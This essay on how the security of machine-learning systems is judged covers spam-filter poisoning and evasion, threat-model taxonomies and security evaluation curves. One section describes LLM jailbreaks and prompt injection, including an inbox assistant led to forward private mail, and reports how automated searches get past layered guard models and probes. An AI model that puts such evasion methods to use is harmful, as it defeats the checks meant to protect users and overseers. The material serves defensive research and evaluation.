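# Informal security analysis of learning-based systems, compared with systematic evaluation and formal threat models

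## Three kinds of evidence that a learning-based system is secure

The term "learning-based technique" covers two uses of machine learning in computer security. Some techniques use trained models to do security work, such as filtering spam, detecting intruders in network traffic or flagging malicious programs. Others protect trained models from people who want to mislead or misuse them. People who propose a learning-based technique usually claim that it is secure. They may support the claim with a plausible argument and a few experiments, a programme of simulated attacks, or a mathematical proof.

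Much of the early research dealt with spam filters, which illustrate the difficulty well. SpamBayes, a popular filter of the 2000s, splits each email into tokens (mostly words) and scores each token by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the token scores into one score for the message, then uses two thresholds to classify the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. Developers normally test such a filter by holding back part of a mail collection, training on the rest and counting the mistakes on the held-back part. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held back each time. If the filter classifies 99% of the held-back messages correctly, that is good evidence that it works on mail like that in the collection, but rather poor evidence of how it will handle the mail spammers send once it is running.

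The trouble lies in what Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call the stationarity assumption: that training data and evaluation data come from the same probability distribution. Write $P_T$ for the distribution of the training mail and $P_E$ for the distribution of the mail that the filter will face in use. Held-back mail comes from $P_T$, so the error rate on it estimates

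$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\big[\ell(y,f(x))\big],$$

where $x$ is a message, $y$ its true label, $f$ the trained filter and $\ell$ the penalty for a mistake. Users care about the same average taken over $P_E$. If $P_E = P_T$, the two numbers are equal and the held-back mail is a fair stand-in for the future. But Barreno and colleagues model the contest as a game in which the defender moves first, by choosing a learning procedure, and the attacker then chooses $P_E$, in the worst case with full knowledge of the training data and of $f$. Next month's mail therefore depends on the filter itself, and no collection of old mail is a sample of it. Ten times as much old mail would only give a more exact estimate of the wrong number.

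*SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), describes a further weakness that averages hide. A classifier can have excellent test accuracy and still be badly wrong on inputs that rarely occur. Its accuracy can even be 100% if all its errors are on inputs of probability zero. Ordinary users will never meet those inputs, but an attacker can search for them.

A held-out score can mislead even when no attacker targets the particular filter being tested. Fabio Pierazzi of King's College London made this point about Android malware in a 2022 talk at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research meetings. The talk appears in the seminar report *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues. When Pierazzi and his co-workers trained classifiers on older programs and tested them on newer ones, the performance of even state-of-the-art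 classifiers decayed quickly. Cross-validation, which assumes that malware does not change over time, gave them only an upper bound on detection performance.

### What each kind of evidence consists of

An informal security analysis argues in prose that a technique resists attack, without precisely defining the attacker and with at most a few chosen experiments. The developer of the spam filter might argue that spammers cannot disguise the tell-tale words without ruining the sales pitch, and might show that the filter still catches a handful of altered messages. This argument has some merit, and Barreno and colleagues also note that an obfuscated message may be worth less to the spammer, which limits how far obfuscation can go. But the developer has not specified how much the spammers know about the filter, how many words they may add, or whether they can influence its training. So even a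 successful attack may not refute the argument, because the developer can always reply that it did not cover that kind of attacker.

In a systematic adversarial evaluation, testers follow a stated procedure and simulate attackers whose goal, knowledge and capability they have specified. For example, they might specify that the spammer knows every token score, wants a given message to reach the inbox, and may add up to fifty words but remove none. They then search for the best words to add to each of a thousand spam messages and report the attack success rate, here the share of messages that reached the inbox.

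A formal guarantee starts from a formal threat model, which is the same kind of description stated in mathematics. The guarantee is a proof that no attacker within that model succeeds, or that none succeeds beyond a stated bound. For the spam filter, it would be a proof that no choice of fifty words gets more than, say, 2% of the thousand messages through.

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of altered versions of a spam message $x$ that the threat model allows, and let $S^*$ be the share of spam messages for which at least one version in $\Phi(x)$ gets past the filter. If testers search $\Phi(x)$ and get a share $\hat{S}$ of the messages through, they have shown that $S^* \ge \hat{S}$. A proof gives an upper bound $\bar{S}$, so that $S^* \le \bar{S}$. If the testers get no messages through, they have shown only that $S^* \ge 0$, which is true of any filter, so the value of the test depends entirely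 on how good the search was. An informal analysis gives no bound, because neither $\Phi$ nor $S^*$ is defined without a threat model.

Describing an attacker precisely is different from proving something about that attacker, though people often confuse the two. Barreno and colleagues gave a precise description but no proof when they attacked the SpamBayes filter through its training data. Their attacker could write any message body but had only limited control over the headers, and every message from the attacker entered the training set labeled "spam". In their dictionary attack, the attacker fills emails with an enormous vocabulary, so that after retraining the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to filter out legitimate mail.

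The researchers built training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public corpus of 92,189 emails and varied the share of attack mail. An idealised attack containing every possible token quickly made the filter mislabel all legitimate mail. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups did considerably more damage than an English dictionary because it included slang and misspellings that people use. Even the dictionary raised the false positive rate to 10%, which the researchers judged high enough to make a spam filter unusable. These results are experimental evidence about a precisely specified attacker, not a formal proof.

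A proof covers only the threat model it starts from. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proves a lower bound on the number of data points an attacker must inject to shift a simple anomaly detector towards accepting a chosen intrusion. The proof assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data. The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of past data and retrains only on points it has already accepted. The paper explicitly presents this design as an illustration, not as the state of the art. The bound does not apply to other detectors, or to an attacker who steals an administrator's password.

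### The parts of a threat model

Papernot and colleagues state the general rule that a system's security is measured against the adversaries its designers meant it to withstand. A security claim without a threat model is therefore incomplete, like a claim that a bridge is strong enough without any mention of the load. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

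The goal is what the attacker wants to happen, such as getting a particular message into the inbox or keeping a competitor's mail out of it. Knowledge has four components in this scheme: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm (including the objective it minimises) and the trained parameters. An attacker may know each of these exactly, approximately or hardly at all. Capability covers which data the attacker can change and under what constraints. For instance, someone who alters a malicious program to get it past a detector must keep it able to do its damage. Barreno and colleagues add that when the attacker can reach the training data, the fraction under the attacker's control matters a good deal, because it is hard to see how a model could learn anything useful from data that an enemy controls completely.

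The standard taxonomy of attacks, which the Berkeley group around Barreno introduced in 2006, sorts them along three axes. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the finished model's weaknesses without affecting training. The second axis is the kind of security violation. In an integrity attack, harmful input passes as harmless. In an availability attack, the system makes so many mistakes, typically by blocking legitimate input, that people can no longer use it. The table gives spam examples adapted from the 2010 paper.

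| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | A spammer sends harmless mail containing the words of a planned campaign, so that the retrained filter lets the campaign through | A spammer sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks legitimate mail |
| **Exploratory** | A spammer misspells tell-tale words or swaps them for rarer synonyms | A spammer puts the victim's address in the sender line of a huge campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |

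*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as another kind of violation. The attacker uses the model's responses to infer confidential information, such as the contents of the emails used to train a filter.

The remaining axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, where the attacker cares about any input of a broad class. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is indiscriminate. Barreno and colleagues also tried a targeted version, which a trader might use to stop a rival from receiving an order. The attacker guesses some of the words in one expected email and sends spam containing them. When each word was guessed correctly half the time, the attack affected that email about as much as the Usenet list affected mail in general.

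These categories determine which errors matter when judging a security claim. Missed spam matters for an integrity attack, and blocked legitimate mail matters for an availability attack. A developer who reports only how much spam gets through under attack has given no evidence that the filter withstands availability attacks.

### Attacks and attackers

Exploratory and causative attacks are more often called evasion and poisoning. In evasion, an attacker manipulates the inputs to a trained model, as when a spammer pads a message with words that are common in legitimate mail. In poisoning, the attacker manipulates the data from which a model learns. The dictionary attack is one example, and Huang and colleagues describe a more gradual one against a detector that looks for unusual volumes of traffic in a large computer network. The attacker sends extra traffic along the route they later intend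 to flood, adding a little more each week, until the retrained detector treats big swings on that route as normal. With weekly increases of 5% or 15%, the detector missed a markedly larger share of attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

White-box access is full access to a model's internals, and black-box access is access to its inputs and outputs only. A spammer with a copy of the filter can read the token scores and pick the most useful words to add, while one without a copy can open an account with the same mail provider, send test messages to it and see which arrive. Biggio and Roli caution that black-box attackers are never wholly ignorant, because they know what the model is for and so have a fair idea of what data it learned from and what kind of features it uses. These attackers can train a substitute on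 similar data, work out an attack against it and check whether the attack works on the real target. Biggio and Roli also describe white-box tests as giving empirical upper bounds on the harm an attack can do. This is right for attackers who know less than the tester, provided the tester searches well, since a poor search can underestimate the harm.

How much knowledge to grant the attacker is partly a matter of convention, and the convention in security is to grant a great deal. Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A spam filter fails this standard if it works only until spammers learn which words it weighs most heavily. Barreno and colleagues adopted the substance of the principle in 2006 when they assumed, as standard security practice,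 that the learning algorithm is common knowledge.

It is less obvious what should count as the key of a trained model. The training data is one candidate, but they doubted that keeping it secret helps much, since attackers usually know something about the subject already, and anyone who can obtain a publicly distributed classifier can test attacks on it at leisure. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a study of a widely used type of classifier, the attacker even knows the exact training set. The paper concedes that this is generally unrealistic, but defends the assumption because it yields a worst-case analysis and because a real attacker could use similar data instead.

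An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces. Biggio and Roli describe how, in 2005, spammers began putting their messages inside attached pictures to get past text filters. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam pictures and software that reads text in images. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, an adaptive attack that defeated both defences. A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks gathered before the defence was built or tested, such as an archive of last year's spam pictures. A signature filter would score perfectly on the archive its signatures came from, but that score would not show how well the filter would work once spammers changed their methods.

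Two terms more recent than the taxonomy above apply to large language models, the systems trained on text that underlie chat assistants. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do something its developer forbids. For example, a user might ask for dangerous instructions disguised as a scene for a novel. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in content the model reads, that makes it act against its user's intent. For example, an assistant summarising someone's inbox might open an email containing a hidden command to forward private correspondence to a stranger, and carry it out.

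Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both forms of evasion, since the attacker manipulates only the model's inputs, but their threat models differ. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes the whole request, whereas in a prompt injection, the user is the victim and the attacker controls only part of what the model reads. When the output is free text, someone also has to decide which outputs count as a success for the attacker before testing can begin. Testers of spam filters mostly avoid this problem. Barreno and colleagues confined their analysis to classifying inputs as harmful or benign, where a mistake is easy to define.

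### The question from 2006 to 2022

Biggio and Roli trace research on these attacks to 2004, when studies of spam filtering showed that a few careful changes to an email could fool a simple filter and leave the message readable. The general question came two years later, when Barreno and colleagues titled a paper "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" They offered the taxonomy, the bound for the spherical detector and a set of possible defences that they called speculative, but no yes-or-no answer. They also warned that if researchers characterise an algorithm by its performance against one particular type of attack, adversaries will devise types that the evaluation did not represent well, and an arms race will follow. They listed security proofs among the most important areas for further work.

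In September 2012, a Dagstuhl workshop brought together researchers from machine learning and computer security. In the workshop's manifesto, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) wrote that there had so far been only limited research into learning techniques with provable robustness guarantees. They listed developing formal approaches with such guarantees among the priorities.

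The field then grew quickly, especially after researchers showed in 2014 that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool deep neural networks for object recognition. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject within two years. Yet in announcing the Dagstuhl seminar of July 2022, the organisers wrote that despite a substantial body of research there was still "no comprehensive theory and design methodology" for the security of machine learning. Biggio and colleagues added in their summary that most proposed defences rest on heuristics and lack formal guarantees about real-world performance. The questions they set the participants included whether machine learning can be secure in all settings and whether anyone can formalise robustness against adversaries. Seminar organisers have some reason to stress what is missing, but these organisers had worked on both attacks and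 defences for years, and the gap they described in 2022 is recognisably the one in the 2013 manifesto.

People who build and study learning-based systems disagree about what evidence is enough to call one secure. Some hold that a careful argument with a few well-chosen experiments is enough for many purposes. In their view, fully specifying the attacker takes more effort than early or low-stakes work can justify, and the specification may fit real attackers badly anyway. Others want every security claim tested by a stated procedure against simulated attackers who adapt to the defence and whose goal, knowledge and capability are written down. A third group calls a technique secure only when someone has proved it secure within a formal threat model, because testing can reveal an attack but cannot prove that none exists.

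## The case for informal analysis and selected experiments

Few researchers defend informal security analysis in principle, but many practise it. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers for ten common mistakes. They chose the papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences. All 30 used machine learning prominently, on topics from malware detection to ad blocking. Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present to settle disputes. They recorded each mistake as present, partly present, absent or unclear from the text, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They also counted a mistake as absent if the authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it. Before these discussions, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is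 perfect agreement and anything above 0.8 counts as reliable.

Every paper had at least three of the ten mistakes. One is an inappropriate threat model, which leaves out attacks on the learning component itself, such as evasion and poisoning. Another is lab-only evaluation, which means testing the system only in a laboratory and not discussing its practical limits. The reviewers found each of these two mistakes at least partly present in more than half of the papers. The papers discussed only 22% of all the problems the reviewers found in them.

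Arp and colleagues then wrote to 135 of the papers' authors. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the 30 papers. All accepted that their paper might suffer from at least one of the mistakes, and they admitted to 2.77 on average. Their overall agreement with the reviewers' findings was 63%. Asked about the field in general, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluation is frequent. They tended to regard only three of the mistakes as easy to avoid, and these did not include lab-only evaluation or an inappropriate threat model. Authors who sympathised with the project were probably more likely to reply, and Arp and colleagues concede that their choice of papers is not free from bias. The sample also covers only techniques that use machine learning for security, not those that protect models. But these papers had passed review at the most selective venues in the field, so there is little reason to expect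 better elsewhere. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a similar review of 72 papers on the security of language models, found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper, though many of those pitfalls concern data handling and reporting rather than attackers.

Informal analysis may be common for good reasons. A defender could argue that real attackers mostly use crude, low-effort methods, so thinking carefully about those methods covers most of the danger. The defender could add that the model is one part of a larger system, and the other parts will stop much of what gets past it. Full evaluation also takes a lot of resources, and demanding it of every new idea would lead people to abandon good ideas early. On this view, it is often sensible to stop at a careful argument and a few well-chosen experiments.

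Most of the researchers who supply these premises would reject the conclusion. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues the points about systems and cost forcefully, but calls for the field to agree on formal threat models and acceptable evaluation criteria. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on a full-access examination of deployed systems with millions of users, and advises developers to plan for adaptive attackers who know the defences. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveys practitioners and calls for threat models closer to practice. All three papers criticise researchers for using unrealistic threat models, but none proposes working without a threat model.

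### What real attackers do

Much research on evasion assumes an attacker who computes gradients, which measure how the model's output would shift with each small change to the input. Computing them exactly requires white-box access. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers use simple tactics. Some of their evidence comes from a deployed detector of phishing web pages. According to Eykholt and colleagues' summary, the detector's inputs included small traces of adversarial ones, none of which used a published attack algorithm. The attackers had relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling.

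*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends this argument to network intrusion detectors. Attackers cannot see the model's gradients, and outsiders are not meant to query the detector. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, so an attacker cannot vary them freely. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks impose a large burden in this field for little benefit. This is close to the case for informal analysis, but it concerns which defences are worth adopting and applies to only one kind of system.

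Grosse and colleagues put 43 questions to 271 people who work with AI in industry, including whether outsiders could touch their training data or query their models. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or get no access at all. Research on poisoning assumed that attackers could alter a larger share of the training data than they can in practice, and research on black-box evasion assumed too many queries. Yet all six types of attack that Grosse and colleagues considered were relevant in practice. They concluded that companies need protection, because some versions of the attacks need little data or few queries. The respondents were volunteers recruited largely through social media and professional networks. The survey also measured only access, so it cannot show how often attacks happen.

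Evtimov and colleagues judged crude attacks on deployed systems to be more probable than sophisticated ones and just as hard to defend against. They cite researchers who made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting false images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings. Eykholt and colleagues describe a 2018 fraud in which two people got past a Chinese facial recognition system using high-definition photographs, a deepfake app and a phone altered to bypass its camera, then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. Even an analyst who considers only crude attackers has to anticipate methods like the altered phone.

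An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the most promising. Eykholt and colleagues compared attacks with and without gradients on an ordinary image classifier that was 93% accurate on clean pictures. A gradient attack cut its accuracy to 2%, and a random search cut it to 43%. When allowed to keep trying, both attacks fooled the classifier on all 100 test pictures. The gradient attack took about 7 queries on average, and the random search took about 63.

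Attackers can also obtain gradients indirectly, through a substitute model. Proofpoint, an email security company, included its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers at a security firm sent it many emails, trained a substitute on the scores and used it to design emails that would evade the real filter. Although this was a test rather than a criminal attack, it shows that a commercial product was vulnerable to the method.

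The evidence about real attackers supports examining crude attacks first. It is less useful for predicting future attacks, because it comes from attackers facing today's defences. Grosse and colleagues observe that attackers act when the benefit exceeds the cost. Attackers who can succeed by misspelling a word have little reason to train a substitute model, but a defence that stops misspellings could give them one, as the history of picture spam suggests.

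### The model as one part of a system

Eykholt and colleagues object that researchers expect a defence to secure an isolated model perfectly, even though organisations deploy models inside systems with logins, monitoring and staff. They illustrate this with a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has white-box access to the detection model, knows all or part of the access logs, and hides one illegitimate request among many decoys. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that even 30% of an average week's log contains about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Anyone with the necessary access probably works in the IT department and could bypass the model.

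Evtimov and colleagues appeal to the work factor, an older principle of computer security which holds that a system need not be impossible to break if breaking it takes more effort than it is worth. In their tests, they found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software and models, and they suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

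Eykholt and colleagues tested a version of this idea. The attacks sent many nearly identical queries in quick succession, so the researchers added a detector called Blacklight, which compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if it finds a near-duplicate. The classifier had already been trained on attack examples, a defense called adversarial training. Without Blacklight, the gradient attack and the random search both eventually succeeded in every trial. With it, the gradient attack succeeded in 7 of 100 trials and the random search in 13. Blacklight raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary pictures and voice commands.

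Eykholt and colleagues then had the attacker send harmless queries between the hostile ones. With 35 harmless rounds in each gap, the two attacks succeeded in 25 and 23 trials. With longer gaps, they succeeded almost every time. The detector still helped somewhat, since the attacker had to send more queries and guess how far back its memory went. But an attacker could also train a substitute model on harmless queries and work offline, which Eykholt and colleagues did not test. How much the surrounding system protects the model therefore depends on what the attacker knows and does, which an informal analysis leaves unspecified.

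The surrounding system can also add weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues often traced vulnerabilities to the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models processed data they weren't built for, a problem that making each model more accurate would not have fixed.

### Layers and shared failures

Developers often respond to imperfect defences by stacking several of them. Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both and the second filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the general formula. If the filters miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same set of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the share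 that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For the two filters here this comes to $0.01+0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, so half of the hoped-for improvement is gone.

People who recommend stacking safeguards usually assume that different-looking safeguards will fail on different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that nobody had measured this for any pair of jailbreak safeguards, so in August 2026 they published measurements for seven. These included a guard model (a separate language model that classifies requests and answers), a filter for improbable text, and two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations. The safeguards protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model. An automated search recombined and mutated prompts to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests, adapting to each safeguard in turn. They ran the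 whole experiment three times.

Without any safeguard, this attacker's search succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut this to 3% and one other safeguard cut it to 65%, while the remaining five made no measurable difference. Yet some of those five look good in simpler tests. One probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, about as many as the filter in the example that misses 10%, but it blocked none of the prompts that the search had optimised against it. An estimate of how well layered safeguards work may therefore start from a miss rate that is too low by a factor of ten, even if the layers are independent.

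The results on shared failures were less clear. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.49 to 0.65 when the guard model was excluded. But two separate runs of the search against the unprotected model correlated at 0.62 on average, mostly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish any pair's correlation from that level. The experiment therefore could not trace the overlap to any similarity between the mechanisms, though it also gave no evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

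These correlations cannot go directly into the formula either, because it assumes that both filters receive the same prompt, whereas the search found a different prompt to beat each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked whole stacks. Without the guard model, the other six layers together let through 57% of attacks, more than the 47% predicted by counting only the requests that had beaten all six separately. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about seven percentage points. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone. The full stack of seven let through 2% and the guard model alone 3%, a difference too small for the experiment to confirm.

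Layering safeguards also increased refusals of harmless requests. The full stack refused 83 of 100, compared with 8 for the unprotected model. Of those 83, 23 were requests that no single safeguard had refused.

Even the guard model's 3% depended on the attacker. In a second test, a language model rewrote its own prompts after reading the target's replies, and 19% of its attacks got past the guard. The main search had recombined stock framing sentences, which the guard recognised as jailbreak attempts, whereas the rewriting model made the request itself look innocent.

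The study tested only single-turn jailbreaks on two small models from 2023, and an automated grader judged most of the answers. On the other model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily, the six layers let through 6%, compared with the 1% predicted from the separate tests. Commercial systems may behave differently, but their developers would have to attack the assembled system to find out, since the separate tests underestimated how much would get through on both models wherever the difference was large enough to measure.

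### The cost of full evaluation

Eykholt and colleagues argue that high standards of evaluation have held back work on defences. Reviewers have grown suspicious because adaptive attacks have broken so many proposals. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), for example, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at one conference. Reviewers now sometimes reject a defence because they suspect an attack exists, without naming one, and authors have little time to run more tests before the decision. Eykholt and colleagues describe a 2020 submission whose reviewer asked for an adaptive evaluation. Its authors answered that they had done one and asked how to improve it, but received no reply. Eykholt and colleagues also counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023.

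The complaint about reviewing is fair, but the count does not show that the field lost good defences, because it would look much the same if most proposed defences did not work. Eykholt and colleagues do not judge whether the rejected proposals they discuss were effective. They do give one example of how early publication can help. AI-Guardian, a defence with known flaws, improved after publication because its authors worked with the people who tested it. This is a good argument for publishing unfinished ideas, but not for calling them secure.

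Testers can also choose something between a few selected experiments and an exhaustive evaluation. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main search evaluated 1.73 million candidate prompts. The rewriting attack evaluated about 58,000, a thirtieth as many, and exposed a weakness in the guard model that the larger search had missed. Although 58,000 prompts is still more than a handful of examples, the amount of work an adaptive test requires depends a good deal on the tester's choice of attack.

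### A source of hypotheses and a first filter

Informal analysis produces ideas worth testing. While examining deployed vision systems, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that physical objects built to fool a model succeed in some frames of a video and fail in others. They suggested treating this inconsistency as a sign of attack. The suggestion is sensible given the observation, and it was worth hearing before a full evaluation. But the observation doesn't show whether the method would work against an attacker who designs objects to fool the model consistently.

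Selected experiments also let researchers discard weak claims with little effort. Arp and colleagues re-examined Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from an ensemble of neural networks, on recorded traffic from a simulated infection with the Mirai malware. They compared it with a rule that counts packets in ten-second windows and flags unusual counts. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The infection in the recording was too conspicuous to justify the more complicated detector. Similarly, Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack included a statistic meant to flag odd-looking text, which blocked none of the harmful requests in any of three kinds of test. A developer could have dropped it or reset its threshold after a single run.

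Selected experiments are much more useful for rejecting a technique than for showing that it works. A filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts that carried one well-known attack suffix, but none of the 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. A developer who ran only the first test would have reported a perfect score, though that result justified only further work on the filter.

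## The case for systematic adversarial evaluation

The filter for improbable text had a perfect score in a test that used only one well-known attack. Advocates of systematic evaluation want the choice of attack to depend less on what a tester happens to think of. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) note that nobody can predict how many attacks, or what kinds, a classifier will face in use. Designers can still state what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and then work out the best attack available to that attacker. Doing this before deployment may let them find weaknesses before an attacker does.

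Testers have to search for harmful inputs because random trials rarely find them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so testers who rely on them can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails.

A threat model also makes a security claim refutable, and Carlini and colleagues expect critics to work within it too. If developers claim that an image classifier withstands one kind of change up to a certain size, a critic who fools it with another kind has learned something useful about its limits but has not refuted the claim.

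### Ad hoc tests

Researchers had been simulating attacks for about ten years before Biggio and colleagues proposed a general procedure. Most studies tested one classifier in one application against one attack, and built the attack with tricks that suited only that application. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) mentions network packets camouflaged as legitimate traffic and spam with doctored text. These studies taught researchers a good deal about particular systems, but a team working on a new application often had to start from scratch and could not easily compare its results with earlier ones.

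Biggio and Roli recount a case in which an ad hoc test misled the people who ran it. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov proposed a learning-based detector of malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. The most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files when the detector used a nonlinear classifier. They admitted they had no rigorous explanation, but suspected the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for nonlinear ones. An attack that followed the classifier's gradient did get past nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable, which means the 0.025% success rate reflected the weakness of the original attack.

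### From an attacker to a test set

Biggio and colleagues propose a four-step procedure that starts with the designer describing the attack scenario. The designer expresses the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that reaches the inbox. The framework extends the four components of knowledge described earlier with feedback, such as the labels that the classifier gives to an attacker's test messages. The description of the attacker's capability also includes whether the attacker can shift the overall proportion of malicious data.

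If the attacker is rational, these assumptions determine the attack as the solution to an optimisation problem, in which the attacker maximises their goal within the limits of their knowledge and capability. The designer still needs a good way to solve the problem, but no longer chooses the attack by personal judgement. A critic who finds the result unrealistic can identify the assumption they reject, change it and rerun the evaluation.

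The second step is a model of the data under attack. Biggio and colleagues keep the stationarity assumption for samples the attacker has left alone, which follow the distribution $p_{\mathcal D}$ of the collected data, and drop it for the rest:

$$p(x\mid y)=\pi_y\,p_{\text{att}}(x\mid y)+(1-\pi_y)\,p_{\mathcal D}(x\mid y).$$

Here $y$ is the class, legitimate or malicious, $\pi_y$ is the share of that class the attacker manipulated, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the distribution of manipulated samples. The training data and the test data each have their own version of the formula. A spammer who disguises every message changes only the test mixture, where $\pi_{\text{spam}}=1$, while a poisoner changes the training mixture. If neither mixture is manipulated and the two classes appear in their usual proportions, the procedure reduces to ordinary performance testing.

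The designer often cannot write down a formula for $p_{\text{att}}$, but can instead generate a pool of simulated attack samples, using any of the older ad hoc techniques, and draw from that. This makes the procedure usable without a full analytical model of a real application and its attackers, which may be very hard to build. The drawbacks, which Biggio and colleagues acknowledge, are that the results depend on the data and that the framework gives only high-level guidance on simulating attacks in a particular field.

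In the third step, the designer builds the training and test sets. For each sample, an algorithm randomly chooses a class, then whether the attacker has manipulated the sample, and draws an example from the matching pool. Suppose a test set will have 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and spammers in the scenario disguise 30% of their messages. The set will contain about 5,000 legitimate emails, 3,500 ordinary spam messages and 1,500 disguised ones.

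The fourth step is to train the classifier on one set and measure it on the other, as in any performance test. The designer then repeats the measurement with stronger attacks, such as ones that change more words per message or poison more training samples. Biggio and Roli call the plot of performance against attack strength a security evaluation curve. Its value at strength zero is the result of a conventional test. Biggio, Corona and colleagues also advise repeating the evaluation for attackers with different knowledge, and published their code and data so that others could rerun and extend the work.

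### Two filters with the same score

A small example shows what the curve adds. A linear spam filter gives every word $i$ a weight $w_i$ and computes

$$g(x)=w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, and $w_0$ is a constant called the bias. The filter passes messages that score below 0 and blocks the rest. The attacker knows all the weights and may change up to $n$ words, either by disguising a word so that the filter no longer recognises it or by adding a new one.

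Filter A recognises four words, with weights of 2.0 for "prize", 1.5 for "free", 1.0 for "winner" and −1.2 for "meeting", and has a bias of −0.9. Filter B has a bias of 0 and recognises many more words. It gives 0.45 to each of eight spam words, including the three spam words that filter A recognises, and −0.45 to each of many words typical of legitimate mail. One spam message contains all eight spam words and none of the legitimate ones. Both filters block it by the same margin, since filter A scores it $2.0+1.5+1.0-0.9=3.6$ and filter B scores it $8\times0.45=3.6$.

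Adding or disguising a word changes a linear filter's score by that word's weight, whatever the other words are. The best attack therefore goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest and makes every change that lowers the score. Against filter A, the spammer disguises "prize", then "free", and then adds "meeting". Against filter B, every useful change lowers the score by 0.45.

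| Words changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from filter A | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 | −1.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Score from filter B | 3.6 | 3.15 | 2.7 | 2.25 | 0 | −0.45 |

The message gets past filter A after three word changes and past filter B after nine. If all spam looked like this message, filter A's security evaluation curve would drop from 100% of spam caught to none at three changed words, and filter B's would do the same at nine. Real messages differ in length and vocabulary, so real curves fall gradually. Biggio and Roli report that before 2010 researchers were already training filters with more even weights to make spammers change more words.

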